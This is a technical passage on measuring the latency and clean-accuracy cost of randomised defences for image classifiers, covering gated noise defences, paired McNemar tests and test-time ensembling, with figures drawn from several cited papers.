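MLPerf also requires each test to last at least 60 seconds, which gives the system's power management time to settle. A GPU may lower its clock speed as it heats up, and NVIDIA's *Hardware/Software Environment for Performance Measurements* notes that poor cooling can slow a chip even before it reaches its temperature limit, because a hotter chip uses more power at the same speed. If the evaluator times the base model first, the defence runs on a hotter chip. Alternating between the two in short blocks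 avoids this.

The runs should use many different images, because some defences take longer on some images than on others. Suppose a gated defence checks every image in 1 millisecond, classifies it in 5 milliseconds, and sends 8% of images through a purifier that takes another 100 milliseconds. The median and the 90th percentile are both 6 milliseconds, the mean is 14 and the 99th percentile is 106. For a gated defence, the evaluator should therefore report the mean and the share of purified images as well. That share may rise under attack, so timing only ordinary images can make the defence look faster than it would be under attack.

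PyTorch's timer normally groups runs into blocks because each synchronisation takes between a few microseconds and a few tens of microseconds. Grouping improves the median for very short operations, but averaging over each block hides the individual slow runs that a high percentile should capture. A classifier that takes 5 milliseconds can be timed one run at a time, since a 10-microsecond synchronisation adds only 0.2%.

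### Why batch size changes the answer

In NVIDIA's ResNet timings, a batch of two images took 7.59 milliseconds, only 0.40 milliseconds more than a single image, because one image leaves much of the GPU idle. Once the GPU is fully busy, processing time increases in proportion to the number of images added.

MLPerf measures latency and throughput in separate scenarios. In the single-stream scenario, the system receives each image only after it has classified the previous one, and MLPerf reports the 90th-percentile latency. In the offline scenario, the system receives at least 24,576 images at once and may process them in any order, and MLPerf reports the throughput. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists both scenarios for image classification with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

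A defence that averages the classifier's outputs over 16 copies gives very different results in the two scenarios. The table uses the invented classifier from earlier and ignores the short time needed to make the copies and average the outputs.

| Images per batch | Base model | Copies to classify | With the defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ms | 16 | 6.4 ms | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 ms | 64 | 17 ms | 3.3 |
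| 16 | 6.4 ms | 256 | 64 ms | 10 |
| 256 | 64 ms | 4,096 | 1,024 ms | 16 |

The defence adds 1.4 milliseconds, or 28%, at batch size 1, but at saturation it cuts throughput from 4,000 images per second to 250. Both results are correct, and an author could report any slowdown from 1.3 to 16 times by choosing the batch size.

Even someone who cares only about latency needs the throughput figure if requests arrive at random. At 200 requests per second, the base model uses 5% of its capacity and the defended one 80%. Requests to the defended model therefore often arrive while the GPU is busy and queue, so users wait longer than the 6.4 milliseconds measured on an idle machine. MLPerf's server scenario sends requests at random times and, for ResNet-50, requires 99% of them to be answered within 15 milliseconds.

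The time for a whole batch also needs a clear label. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that processes 100 examples together in one second. Dividing the time by the number of examples gives 10 milliseconds, but every user waits at least a second for an answer.

### Passes, operations and seconds

Papers also measure a defence's computation by counting network passes or arithmetic operations. These counts don't depend on the machine, so they are useful for checking a timing or planning an experiment, but they leave out much of what makes a defence slow.

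A count of passes leaves out the size of the network. Reddi and colleagues report that ResNet-50 needs 8.2 billion operations per image and the smaller MobileNet-v1 needs 1.138 billion. A defence that ran MobileNet-v1 ten times before ResNet-50 would make eleven passes but need only about 2.4 times the operations of ResNet-50 alone. Forward and backward passes also need separate counts because a backward pass takes more computation.

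Counting operations corrects for size if everyone counts the same way. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations and others count them as one, so another paper might list ResNet-50 at about 4.1 billion. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, lists this inconsistency as a weakness of operation counts. It adds that the counts omit how much of the work can run in parallel, the time spent moving data to and from memory, and the software library. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also concludes that operation counts often fail to predict real speed.

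Dehghani and colleagues compared operation counts with running times on a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts the image into square patches. Halving the patch width from 64 to 32 pixels multiplied the operations by 4.8 and the time by 3.5. Halving it from 16 to 8 pixels multiplied the operations by 4.5 and the time by 5.5. Models with different architectures can also rank differently by operation count than by speed. EfficientNets, which their designers optimised for a low operation count, ran more slowly on a V100 GPU than RegNets and Swin Transformers with similar counts.

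The number of parameters is an even worse guide to speed. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a network with few parameters can still be slow if it uses them repeatedly. Diffusion purification does this by running one network many times, so 100 steps need no more parameters than one.

The running time of the 16-copy defence depends heavily on the code. Suppose the invented classifier needs as many operations as ResNet-50, and the defence adds different random noise to each copy. The three programs below give equally good predictions.

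| Implementation | Forward passes | Operations | Latency for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise made on the GPU, copies run as one batch | 16 | 131 billion | 6.4 ms |
| Noise made on the CPU, copies run as one batch | 16 | 131 billion | 31 ms |
| Noise made on the GPU, copies run one by one in a Python loop | 16 | 131 billion | 80 ms |

The Python loop is slow because each run leaves most of the GPU idle. The program that generates noise on the CPU is slow because 16 ImageNet crops need 2.4 million random numbers, which take 24 milliseconds to generate if the CPU produces 100 million per second. Copying the noisy images to the GPU adds about half a millisecond at 20 gigabytes per second. An operation count reflects almost none of these delays. Adding the noise takes one addition per pixel value, which is negligible next to 131 billion operations, and the usual counting tools don't count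 random-number generation.

Copying data to the GPU can also cause a hidden wait. According to PyTorch's *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* (2026), copying more than 64 kilobytes from ordinary main memory makes the GPU finish its queued work first. An ImageNet crop stored as 32-bit numbers takes 602 kilobytes and a CIFAR-10 image only 12, so the same code might stall on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

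Wall-clock time includes all these effects, so it should be the main result, but it doesn't separate them. A slow result may come from the method, the machine or careless programming, and the pass and operation counts help to tell these apart. If a defence makes 16 passes through the base model but takes 80 times as long at full load, the code probably has a fixable problem.

### When ratios to the base model mislead

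Dividing the defended classifier's time by the base model's time on the same machine removes much of the difference between machines. If the base model takes 5 milliseconds and the defended classifier takes 80, a GPU that runs everything twice as fast reduces these to 2.5 and 40, and the ratio stays at 16. Readers with other hardware can time their own undefended classifier and multiply by this ratio to estimate the defended time.

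This works only if the new machine speeds up both parts equally. The 16-copy defence has a ratio of 1.3 at batch size 1 because the large GPU has spare capacity. On a small processor that one image keeps fully busy, the ratio would be close to 16. A different setup can even change which of two calculations is faster. In PyTorch's recipe, the matrix product took 1.9 times as long as the alternative on a CPU with one thread (one stream of instructions), but 0.6 times as long with 40 threads.

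The ratio also depends on the choice of base model. A purifier that adds one second to every prediction makes a 5-millisecond classifier take 201 times as long, but a 50-millisecond classifier only 21 times as long. The added time is therefore more informative than the ratio for defences that run a separate network, while the ratio is more informative for those that rerun the classifier.

Uneven optimisation can also distort the ratio of defended to undefended time. If a compiler doubles the speed of the base model but cannot handle the defence's code, the ratio nearly doubles even though the defence is no slower. An author could lower the ratio by leaving the base model unoptimised. Publishing both times with the ratio lets readers notice this.

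### What to fix and report

A single setting, such as numerical precision, can change the measured speed a lot. NVIDIA trained ResNet-50 on one GPU at 356 images per second with 32-bit numbers and at 1,156 with mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers where it can. These are training speeds, but a similar gain at inference would offset the slowdown from a defence that needs three passes if only the defended model used mixed precision. A fair comparison therefore requires the same precision for the base model and the defence and, where possible, the same compiler.

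Evaluators have to measure clean accuracy on the same configuration that they time. MLPerf allows optimised versions of ResNet-50 to fall to 99% of the original accuracy, from 76.46% to 75.70%. That tolerance is sensible for comparing hardware, but the 0.76-point loss it permits is more than eight times the 0.09-point drop that Lao and colleagues measured for their defence.

Peak memory, the largest amount of GPU memory in use at any moment, determines which batch sizes are possible. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, which take up about 0.1 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. If each image needs another 10 megabytes while the network runs, a batch of 256 images needs about 2.7 gigabytes, and the 16-copy defence would need 41 gigabytes to process the same batch at once. Defences that compute gradients need more memory per image, because a backward pass uses intermediate results that an ordinary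 prediction can discard. For throughput, each method should run at its fastest batch size within the same memory limit. In the example, the base model needs batches of 256 images to reach full speed, while the defence needs batches of only 16.

A complete entry for the invented defence might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU model, memory and power limit; CPU model; no other programs running |
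| Software | Versions of the GPU driver, CUDA and PyTorch; link to the code |
| Precision and compiler | 32-bit for both models; no compiler |
| Input | 224 × 224 pixels, already decoded and resized |
| Inside the clock | Copy to the GPU, noise, 16 classifier runs, averaging, copy of the label back |
| Runs | 50 for warm-up, then 12,000 on different images, alternating with the base model |
| Latency at batch size 1, median | Base model 5.0 ms; defence 6.4 ms |
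| Latency at batch size 1, 99th percentile | Base model 5.6 ms; defence 7.3 ms |
| Highest throughput | Base model 4,000 images/s in batches of 256; defence 250 images/s in batches of 16 |
| Peak memory at those batch sizes | 2.7 GB for both |
| Passes and operations per image | Base model 1 and 8.2 billion; defence 16 and 131 billion, counting multiplications and additions separately |

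## Measuring the accuracy cost of one random perturbation per image

The main drawback of making one random change to each image is a loss of accuracy. The loss is often below one percentage point, small enough to be confused with measurement error, so the evaluator has to know how large that error is.

### Small Noise Defense

Small Noise Defense, a method from Byun and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma to the image x and classifies the result.

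The noise interferes with the way query-based attackers find a direction in which to change the image. An attacker who sees the class scores can submit x and then x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ a small step. If L is the attacker's measure of how far the classifier is from a mistake, the estimate of the gradient is

g = u × [L(x + μu) − L(x)] / μ

averaged over many directions u. With the defence switched on, each of the two queries gets its own noise, so the difference between the answers reflects the noise as well as the step. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Byun and colleagues found that noise with a sigma of 0.01 made L vary with an average standard deviation of 0.04, where L is the probability of the right class minus the highest probability of any other. The difference between two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.057. If the attacker's step really changed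 L by 0.001, it would take about 3,200 repetitions of the comparison to reduce the random error to the size of that change.

Other attackers see only the predicted label. They query images near the boundary where the label changes, so even slight noise can change it. In four such attacks on CIFAR-10, noise with a sigma of 0.01 changed the label for 19% to 39% of the attackers' queries, but for only 2.1% of ordinary images.

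Byun and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set and the full ImageNet validation set, using five random seeds for the noise. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Sigma | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Loss in points | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.34% | – | 76.13% | – |
| 0.001 | 91.33 ± 0.02% | 0.01 | 76.10 ± 0.02% | 0.03 |
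| 0.01 | 90.57 ± 0.09% | 0.77 | 75.47 ± 0.03% | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 87.56 ± 0.18% | 3.78 | 73.91 ± 0.02% | 2.22 |

The paper cites an earlier finding that accuracy loss grows in proportion to the noise variance, sigma squared. Doubling sigma from 0.01 to 0.02 should therefore multiply the loss by four. The loss grew by a factor of 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on ImageNet, so the rule is good enough for choosing which noise levels to test, but the loss at those levels still has to be measured.

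A variant of the defence multiplies the noise by a random factor between 0 and 1 for each prediction. With a sigma of 0.01, the best version raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.57% to 91.15%. However, the factor averages one half, so this version adds half as much noise on average. Doubling sigma to 0.02 restored the average noise size and lowered accuracy to 90.44%, slightly below the result for constant noise. The gain at 0.01 therefore probably came from adding less noise.

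Byun and colleagues say that their defence barely slows the classifier, but give no timings. The claim is plausible if the GPU generates the noise. Generating it on a CPU at the speed assumed earlier would add 1.5 milliseconds per ImageNet crop, or 30% to a prediction that takes 5 milliseconds.

### Random resizing and padding

Random resizing and padding changes an image's geometry instead of its pixel values. In the version Byun and colleagues tested, the defender enlarges the image by a random factor between 310/299 and 331/299, then places it at a random position on a blank canvas 331/299 times as wide as the original. For a 224-pixel ImageNet crop, the canvas is about 248 pixels wide. It has 23% more area, so a convolutional network needs roughly 23% more computation, though at batch size 1 the running time may increase by less if the GPU is underused.

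Resizing and padding reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.87 points, to 74.26 ± 0.07%. That loss is nearly three times the loss from Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.01. The noise also defended better against the six query-based attacks tested. With 20,000 queries per image, the attacks succeeded on an average of 87.9% of images without a defence, 22.5% with resizing and padding, and 10.0% with the noise. The inventors of the noise defence ran this comparison and used the resizing settings from the original work without tuning them, so a smaller range of enlargement might have reduced accuracy less.

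### Random Noise Defense and the attacker's step

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) study how much noise a defender needs when using the same operation. They argue that the ratio of the defender's noise level ν to the attacker's step μ determines how well the defence works.

Suppose L is nearly linear around the image. The attacker's step of size μ then changes L by an amount proportional to μ. The two answers also differ because each uses an independent draw of noise of size ν. This random difference is typically √2 × ν/μ times as large as the change from the step. With noise of 0.01 and a step of 0.001, it is about 14 times as large as the change the attacker wants to measure. With a step of 0.05, it is only 0.28 times as large.

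Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the expected number of queries. The bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.707)², so raising ν/μ from 1 to 10 increases it about 39 times. An upper bound cannot show that an attack needs that many queries, so the evidence for the defence has to come from the experiments.

The ratio also gives a reason to doubt small noise, because an attacker who knows about the defence can take larger steps. On CIFAR-10, with noise and step size both set to 0.01, a gradient-estimating attack called NES succeeded on almost every image. Qin and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including Byun and colleagues', overestimated the effect of small noise.

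Byun and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they point out that larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate even without a defence. Qin and colleagues agree, and found that raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. This limits how large a step an attacker can use, but it does not make noise of 0.01 an effective defence, because NES already works well with a step of that size. Byun and colleagues ran most of their attacks with default settings and adapted them only by repeating each query and combining the answers, so the low attack success rates they report may not hold against attackers who tune the step.

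Larger noise would restore the ratio but reduce accuracy. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the classifier for 50 passes over training images with added Gaussian noise, so it can tolerate more noise at inference. The table shows their clean accuracies, including those for adversarially trained networks.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.60% | 74.90% |
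| Base model, noise 0.02 | 93.60% | 73.00% |
| Fine-tuned, no noise | 91.72% | 74.70% |
| Fine-tuned, noise 0.05 | 92.40% | 71.15% |
| Adversarially trained, no noise | 89.48% | 61.60% |
| Adversarially trained, noise 0.05 | 87.40% | 58.15% |

In total, the fine-tuned defence lowers accuracy by 4.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.75 on ImageNet. A second control, the fine-tuned network without noise, separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of the noise. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by only 0.20 points and the noise lowers it by the other 3.55. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 4.88 points and the noise appears to raise it by 0.68. A network fine-tuned on noisy images can do better on them than on clean ones, but a gain this small may also be chance. An evaluator who used only the second control would report that the CIFAR-10 defence does not reduce accuracy.

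The extra noise improved robustness. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's step and number of repeated queries, and let it change each pixel value by up to 0.05. With noise of 0.02 on the original CIFAR-10 network, NES failed on 5.0% of images, and the Square attack, which changes random square patches, failed on 11.6%. With fine-tuning and noise of 0.05, the failure rates rose to 51.6% for NES and 37.8% for Square.

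### Single-draw accuracy and its two sources of error

A randomised defence may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability, over all possible draws of the noise, that the defence classifies image i correctly. Single-draw accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the test images, which is the accuracy users get if the system runs the defence once per image. A defence that averages its answers over several draws needs a separate measurement.

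An evaluator can estimate single-draw accuracy by running the defence once on every test image and counting the correct answers. Two things make the result uncertain. Another seed would give different noise, and another set of test images would contain more or fewer difficult ones. For one run on n randomly chosen images, the standard error from both sources together is

√(A × (1 − A) / n)

where A is the accuracy as a fraction. About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the two full test sets and for a subset of 512 images, which an evaluator might use for a very slow defence.

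| Number of images | Accuracy near 90% | Accuracy near 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With 512 images and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.6 percentage points either way. A loss of 0.77 points would be too small to detect by comparing two such accuracies.

The ImageNet figures from Qin and colleagues may contain an error of this kind. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. If they also measured clean accuracy on that sample, the standard error of that accuracy is about 1.4 points. That would explain why they report 74.90% for torchvision's ResNet-50, while Byun and colleagues report 76.13% for a ResNet-50 from the same library on all 50,000 images.

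The standard deviation between seeds measures only the error from the random noise. For a sigma of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and the formula gives a total standard error of 0.29 points. Variances add, so the noise accounts for about a tenth of the total variance and the choice of test images for the rest. Averaging over five seeds lowers the total standard error only from 0.29 to 0.28 points. On ImageNet, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03 points and the total standard error is 0.19 points.

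More seeds therefore make the result more precise for these images but do little to improve the estimate for new ones. Treating five runs on the same 10,000 images as 50,000 independent results would be a mistake. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which matters if the claim is about an architecture and not just one checkpoint.

### A paired test for small losses

The comparison is much more precise if the evaluator runs the base model and the defence on the same images. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the images that one classifies correctly and the other does not. If the defence misclassifies b images that the base model classified correctly, and correctly classifies c images that the base model misclassified, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, where n is the total number of images.

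The CIFAR-10 result for a sigma of 0.01 shows how much this helps. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points, a net loss of 77 images out of 10,000. The label changed on 2.1% of ordinary images, so at most about 210 predictions switched between right and wrong. The following counts are invented, but they match the published accuracies and come close to that maximum.

| | Correct with the defence | Wrong with the defence |
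|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | 8,991 | 143 |
| Wrong without it | 66 | 800 |

McNemar's test asks whether the 209 changes could plausibly be an even split between losses and gains. It calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (143 − 66) / √209 = 5.3

If the defence made no difference, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance less than 5% of the time. The loss is therefore well established, and z would be even larger with fewer than 209 changes. An evaluator with only the two accuracies would have to combine their separate standard errors, which gives a standard error of 0.41 points for the difference. The loss would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold.

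The standard error of the paired difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here it is 0.14 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.05 points. If fewer than about 25 images change, it is safer to calculate the exact probability that a fair coin would give such an uneven split. To get the standard error with several draws per image, the evaluator can subtract the base model's result (0 or 1) from the share of correct draws for each image, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n.

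A small difference in accuracy can be uncertain even when results vary little between seeds, as the variant with randomly scaled noise shows. Its accuracy was 91.15 ± 0.04%, against 91.34% for the base model. The gap of 0.19 points is almost five times the standard deviation between seeds, but it amounts to only 19 images. If the defence made 60 correct predictions wrong and 41 wrong predictions right, z would be 19/√101 = 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across seeds, the defence reliably classifies about 19 fewer images correctly on this test set, but on another 10,000 images the loss might be 40 or zero.

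The CIFAR-10 gain of 0.68 points from adding noise to the fine-tuned network is similarly uncertain. Qin and colleagues report only the two accuracies, which put the gain at about 1.8 standard errors. Counting how many images went from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, could settle whether the gain is real, and anyone who runs both versions already has the data.

### Changed answers and uneven losses

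Random noise can change more predictions than the drop in accuracy suggests. Byun and colleagues found that noise with a sigma of 0.001 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000, but changed the predicted label on 0.2% of ordinary images, or about 20 in 10,000. Most of these changes either offset each other, with some correcting errors and others introducing them, or replaced one wrong label with another.

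The disagreement rate is the share of images for which the defended classifier and its base model return different labels. It matters when other software depends on the base model's labels, for example if a photo service has already used them to sort its users' pictures. The evaluator should split the disagreements into correct answers lost, correct answers gained, and changes from one wrong label to another. McNemar's test uses the first two counts.

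A randomised defence can also give the same image different labels on different runs. If an image gets its usual label with probability 0.9 and one other label with probability 0.1, two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The evaluator can run the defence twice on every image with different seeds and count how often the labels differ. A high rate means that users may get two answers for the same photograph, and it helps an attacker who can resubmit an image until the classifier makes a mistake.

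Losses may also fall mainly on a few classes. An average loss of 0.77 points on CIFAR-10 could mean 0.77 points in every class, or 7.7 points in one class and none in the other nine. Noise might hide the fine texture that separates two similar animals while leaving ships and lorries recognisable. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a paired comparison in which 21 of them change has a standard error of about 0.46 points. A table of all ten losses with their standard errors is therefore practical. However, the chance that at least one of ten classes appears significant by luck is about 40%, so a single class slightly above the threshold is weak evidence of a real loss.

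ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by up to two points. If 2% of answers change at random, each class has one change on average, but about 19 of the 1,000 classes will have four or more. A list of the worst classes would then largely reflect chance. One solution is to pick the worst classes using half the images and report their losses on the other half. Another is to combine related classes, such as all dog breeds, before comparing them.

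### Defending only low-confidence images

A gated defence is meant to avoid most of these losses by leaving most ordinary images unchanged. The method in *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2024) first runs the classifier normally. If the confidence (the highest class probability) is at least a threshold τ, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it applies a defence such as random noise and classifies the image again.

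The method relies on label-only attacks having to query images near the boundary between two classes. Such an attack typically blends the original image with one from another class and searches for the point where the label switches. In one example, the classifier gives a picture of a cat a 97.7% probability of being a cat. As the attacker blends in a picture of a bird, this falls to 69.0%, then 57.1% and finally 44.0%, while "bird" reaches 44.1%. For images near the boundary, the two leading classes have almost equal probabilities, so neither can be much above one half. The defence is active for exactly these images.

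The table shows results for noise of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, including some from the full version of *Closing the Gap* (2023). The attack, PopSkipJump, was designed for randomised classifiers. It was allowed 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 perturbation of at most 3.

| Images that receive noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 47% |
| Confidence below 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
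| Confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
| Confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| Confidence below 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| All | 82% | 71% |

Gating at a confidence threshold of 0.8 reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 13 percentage points to one. Most of the 13-point loss came from images that the classifier had recognised with high confidence, so confidence is a poor predictor of whether noise will change an answer. On ImageNet, with the same noise and a threshold of 0.5, clean accuracy was 79% with the gate, 76% without it, and 81% for the base model.

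The clean accuracies come from the full test sets, but the robust accuracies come from only 100 images and so have a standard error of about five points. The full version of *Closing the Gap* reports the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy under the same attack twice, once with the noise results and once with the random cropping results. One figure is 47% and the other is 41%. The gains the paper reports for these two defences on CIFAR-10, eight or nine points, are not much larger than this six-point difference between undefended runs.

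### Gating by how far the features move

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses a different gate for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of written class names. It adds strong uniform noise of up to 24/255 to the image and measures the drift, which is the distance between the features with and without the noise. Under weak noise, adversarial images drift slightly less than ordinary ones, and an earlier defence used this difference to detect them. Under strong noise, adversarial images drift much more than ordinary ones. The gate applies a defence only when the drift exceeds 0.85.

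On eight specialised image collections, undefended CLIP had an average clean accuracy of 76.1%. The earlier defence, which takes five gradient steps to push the image's features away from their starting point, lowered this to 61.7% with its own weak-noise gate. Switching to the strong-noise gate raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and lowered accuracy on adversarial images only from 69.7% to 69.6%. For ImageNet and four of its variants, the paper's main results combine clean and adversarial accuracy into one mean, which rose from 56.1% to 66.2%.

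Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight collections used for these results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Their attacks targeted CLIP without any defence, and an attacker who knew about the gate could try to keep the drift below 0.85. The gate does not suit adversarially trained versions of CLIP, because ordinary and adversarial images drift by similar amounts in those models.

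### The latency of a gated defence

Let G be the time for the gate, including the undefended prediction, and D the extra time for an image that the gate selects. If the gate selects a share g of the images, then

mean latency = G + g × D

Both gates already produce the undefended answer, so an image that passes needs no further work. If a gate did not produce it, the formula would also need to include (1 − g) times the time for an ordinary prediction.

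Zimmer and colleagues do not measure latency, but it can be estimated from the classifier's confidences. The full version of *Closing the Gap* reports that 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images have a confidence above 0.9. The classifier is right on 95% of images, so selecting those with confidence below 0.9 selects between 9.5% and 14.5% of all images, depending on how many misclassified images are included. The mean is then about 1.1 forward passes per image. Without a gate, the same noise defence needs only one pass, because it never classifies the original image. Gating preserves accuracy here but makes the defence slower on average, and a selected image takes twice as long.

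A gate saves time only when the defence is slow. Malik and colleagues also apply their gate to a defence that combines the original image's features with the average features of ten noisy copies, which takes 11 passes. The gate needs one extra pass and exempts 90.34% of ordinary images in the eight collections from the defence, so g is 9.66%. They publish no timings with their main results, but readers can easily count the passes.

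| Set-up | Mean passes, ordinary images | Most passes for one image |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass, no gate | 1 | 1 |
| One noisy pass, gate at confidence 0.9 | about 1.1 | 2 |
| Ten noisy copies, no gate | 11 | 11 |
| Ten noisy copies, drift gate | 3.0 | 12 |

The drift gate reduces the mean number of passes per image by 73%, but it doesn't speed up the slowest requests, because every selected image goes through both the gate and the whole defence. With 9.66% of images selected, the 90th percentile is two passes and the 95th is 12. The gate therefore makes a strict limit on every request slightly harder to meet.

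The mean number of passes also depends on the traffic. If 10% of incoming images were adversarial and the gate caught all of them, the share of images selected for the defence would rise from 9.66% to 18.7%, and the mean from 3.0 to 3.9 passes. An attacker who sent only images that trigger the defence could raise the mean to 12. The operator must therefore either buy enough hardware for that case or accept delays during an attack.

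Processing images in batches can also remove the benefit for ordinary requests. If the gate selects 9.66% of images independently, at least one selected image appears in 56% of batches of eight and 99.8% of batches of 64. If a program returns all the answers in a batch together, nearly every user of the larger batches waits for the defence. To avoid this, the program has to return finished answers immediately and collect the selected images into separate batches, which adds a wait for those batches to fill.

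## Measuring defences that average several perturbed copies

The accuracy of a defence that averages several perturbed copies depends on how it perturbs the copies and how it merges the results, so an evaluator has to record both. Authors use "ensembling" for several merging rules, which can give different answers from the same copies.

### Voting, averaging probabilities and averaging features

Suppose a defender makes three altered copies of an image and the classifier gives the probabilities in the first three rows.

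| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Copy 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Copy 3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Majority vote | **2 votes** | 1 vote | 0 votes |
| Average of the probabilities | 33.7% | **36.3%** | 30.0% |
| Average of the features before the last layer | 23% | 35% | **42%** |

A majority vote returns "cat" because it ignores how confident each answer is. Averaging the probabilities returns "dog" because copy 3 is so confident.

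Averaging the features gives "fox", which is not the top class for any of the copies. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the image, and the last layer computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of them. Averaging the features just before this layer therefore gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. Because the usual conversion from scores to probabilities uses exponentials, averaging the scores is equivalent to multiplying each class's three probabilities, taking the cube root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. One very low probability greatly reduces that class's final probability, as happens to "cat" here.

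A defence can also average the features at an earlier layer and let the remaining layers process the average. The copies' separate outputs then don't determine the defence's prediction. Features at earlier layers still record where things are in the image, so a defence that shifts the copies has to shift their features back before averaging.

### What more copies do to accuracy

More copies make the answer of a randomised defence steadier, but not always more accurate. In a two-class problem, if the classifier gets an image right on 60% of noisy copies, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three copies and 84.6% with 25. If it gets the image right on only 40% of copies, the vote is right 35.2% of the time with three copies and 15.4% with 25. Adding copies moves the vote on each image closer to always right or always wrong, so clean accuracy rises only if the gains on images the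 classifier usually gets right outweigh the losses on those it usually gets wrong.

The evaluator has to run the complete defence at every number of copies a user might choose. If the copies are random, repeating the whole run with different seeds shows how much the results still vary after averaging.

### Test-time transformation ensembling

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) average the class scores of the original image, its mirror image and several crops. To crop a CIFAR-10 image, they add a four-pixel border and cut out a window of the original size. They pick the window positions at random once and keep them fixed, so the defended classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, and AutoAttack can attack the whole defence.

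They tested 13 sets of copies on two adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is its accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Images averaged | Passes | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 84.92% | 53.11% | 65.32% |
| Original and mirror image | 2 | 85.07% | 54.81% | 65.38% |
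| Original and 4 crops | 5 | 84.87% | 53.34% | 65.74% |
| Original, mirror image, 4 crops | 6 | 85.11% | 54.43% | 65.76% |
| Original, mirror image, 3 crops, 3 mirrored crops | 8 | 85.14% | 55.49% | 65.87% |
| Original, mirror image, 4 crops, 4 mirrored crops | 10 | 85.13% | 55.49% | 65.85% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes on CIFAR-10 and rises by about half a point on ImageNet. For robustness, the choice of copies matters more than their number. Adding only the mirror image gives 1.70 points with one extra pass, while adding four crops gives 0.23 points with four extra passes. The largest gain, 2.38 points, takes eight passes. It is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of 13 results on the same test images. For comparison, the larger of the two Wang models on RobustBench needs about 6.4 times the computation of the smaller one and is 3.4 points more robust, though it starts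 from a stronger base.

On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best set of copies changed clean accuracy by −0.18 to +0.29 percentage points, averaging +0.02. An ordinary ResNet-18 improved more, from 92.58% to 93.42%. That is a net gain of 84 correctly classified images, which would be 4.8 standard errors if 3% of the images switched between right and wrong.

These changes stay small only when the copies resemble the training images. All the networks above were trained on mirrored and cropped images. When Pérez and colleagues trained a TRADES network without crops and then added one to four crops at inference, its clean accuracy fell from 82.40% to between 77.03% and 81.28%. Adding a blurred copy to the usual TRADES network lowered clean accuracy from 84.92% to between 76.78% and 81.59%, depending on the blur. Robust accuracy also fell in every case. Anyone applying the method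 to a downloaded checkpoint should first check which alterations its training included.

### Randomised smoothing: prediction and certification

Randomised smoothing returns the class that the classifier is most likely to choose when random Gaussian noise is added to the image. Nobody can compute this class exactly for a neural network, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives two algorithms that estimate it, which need very different amounts of computation.

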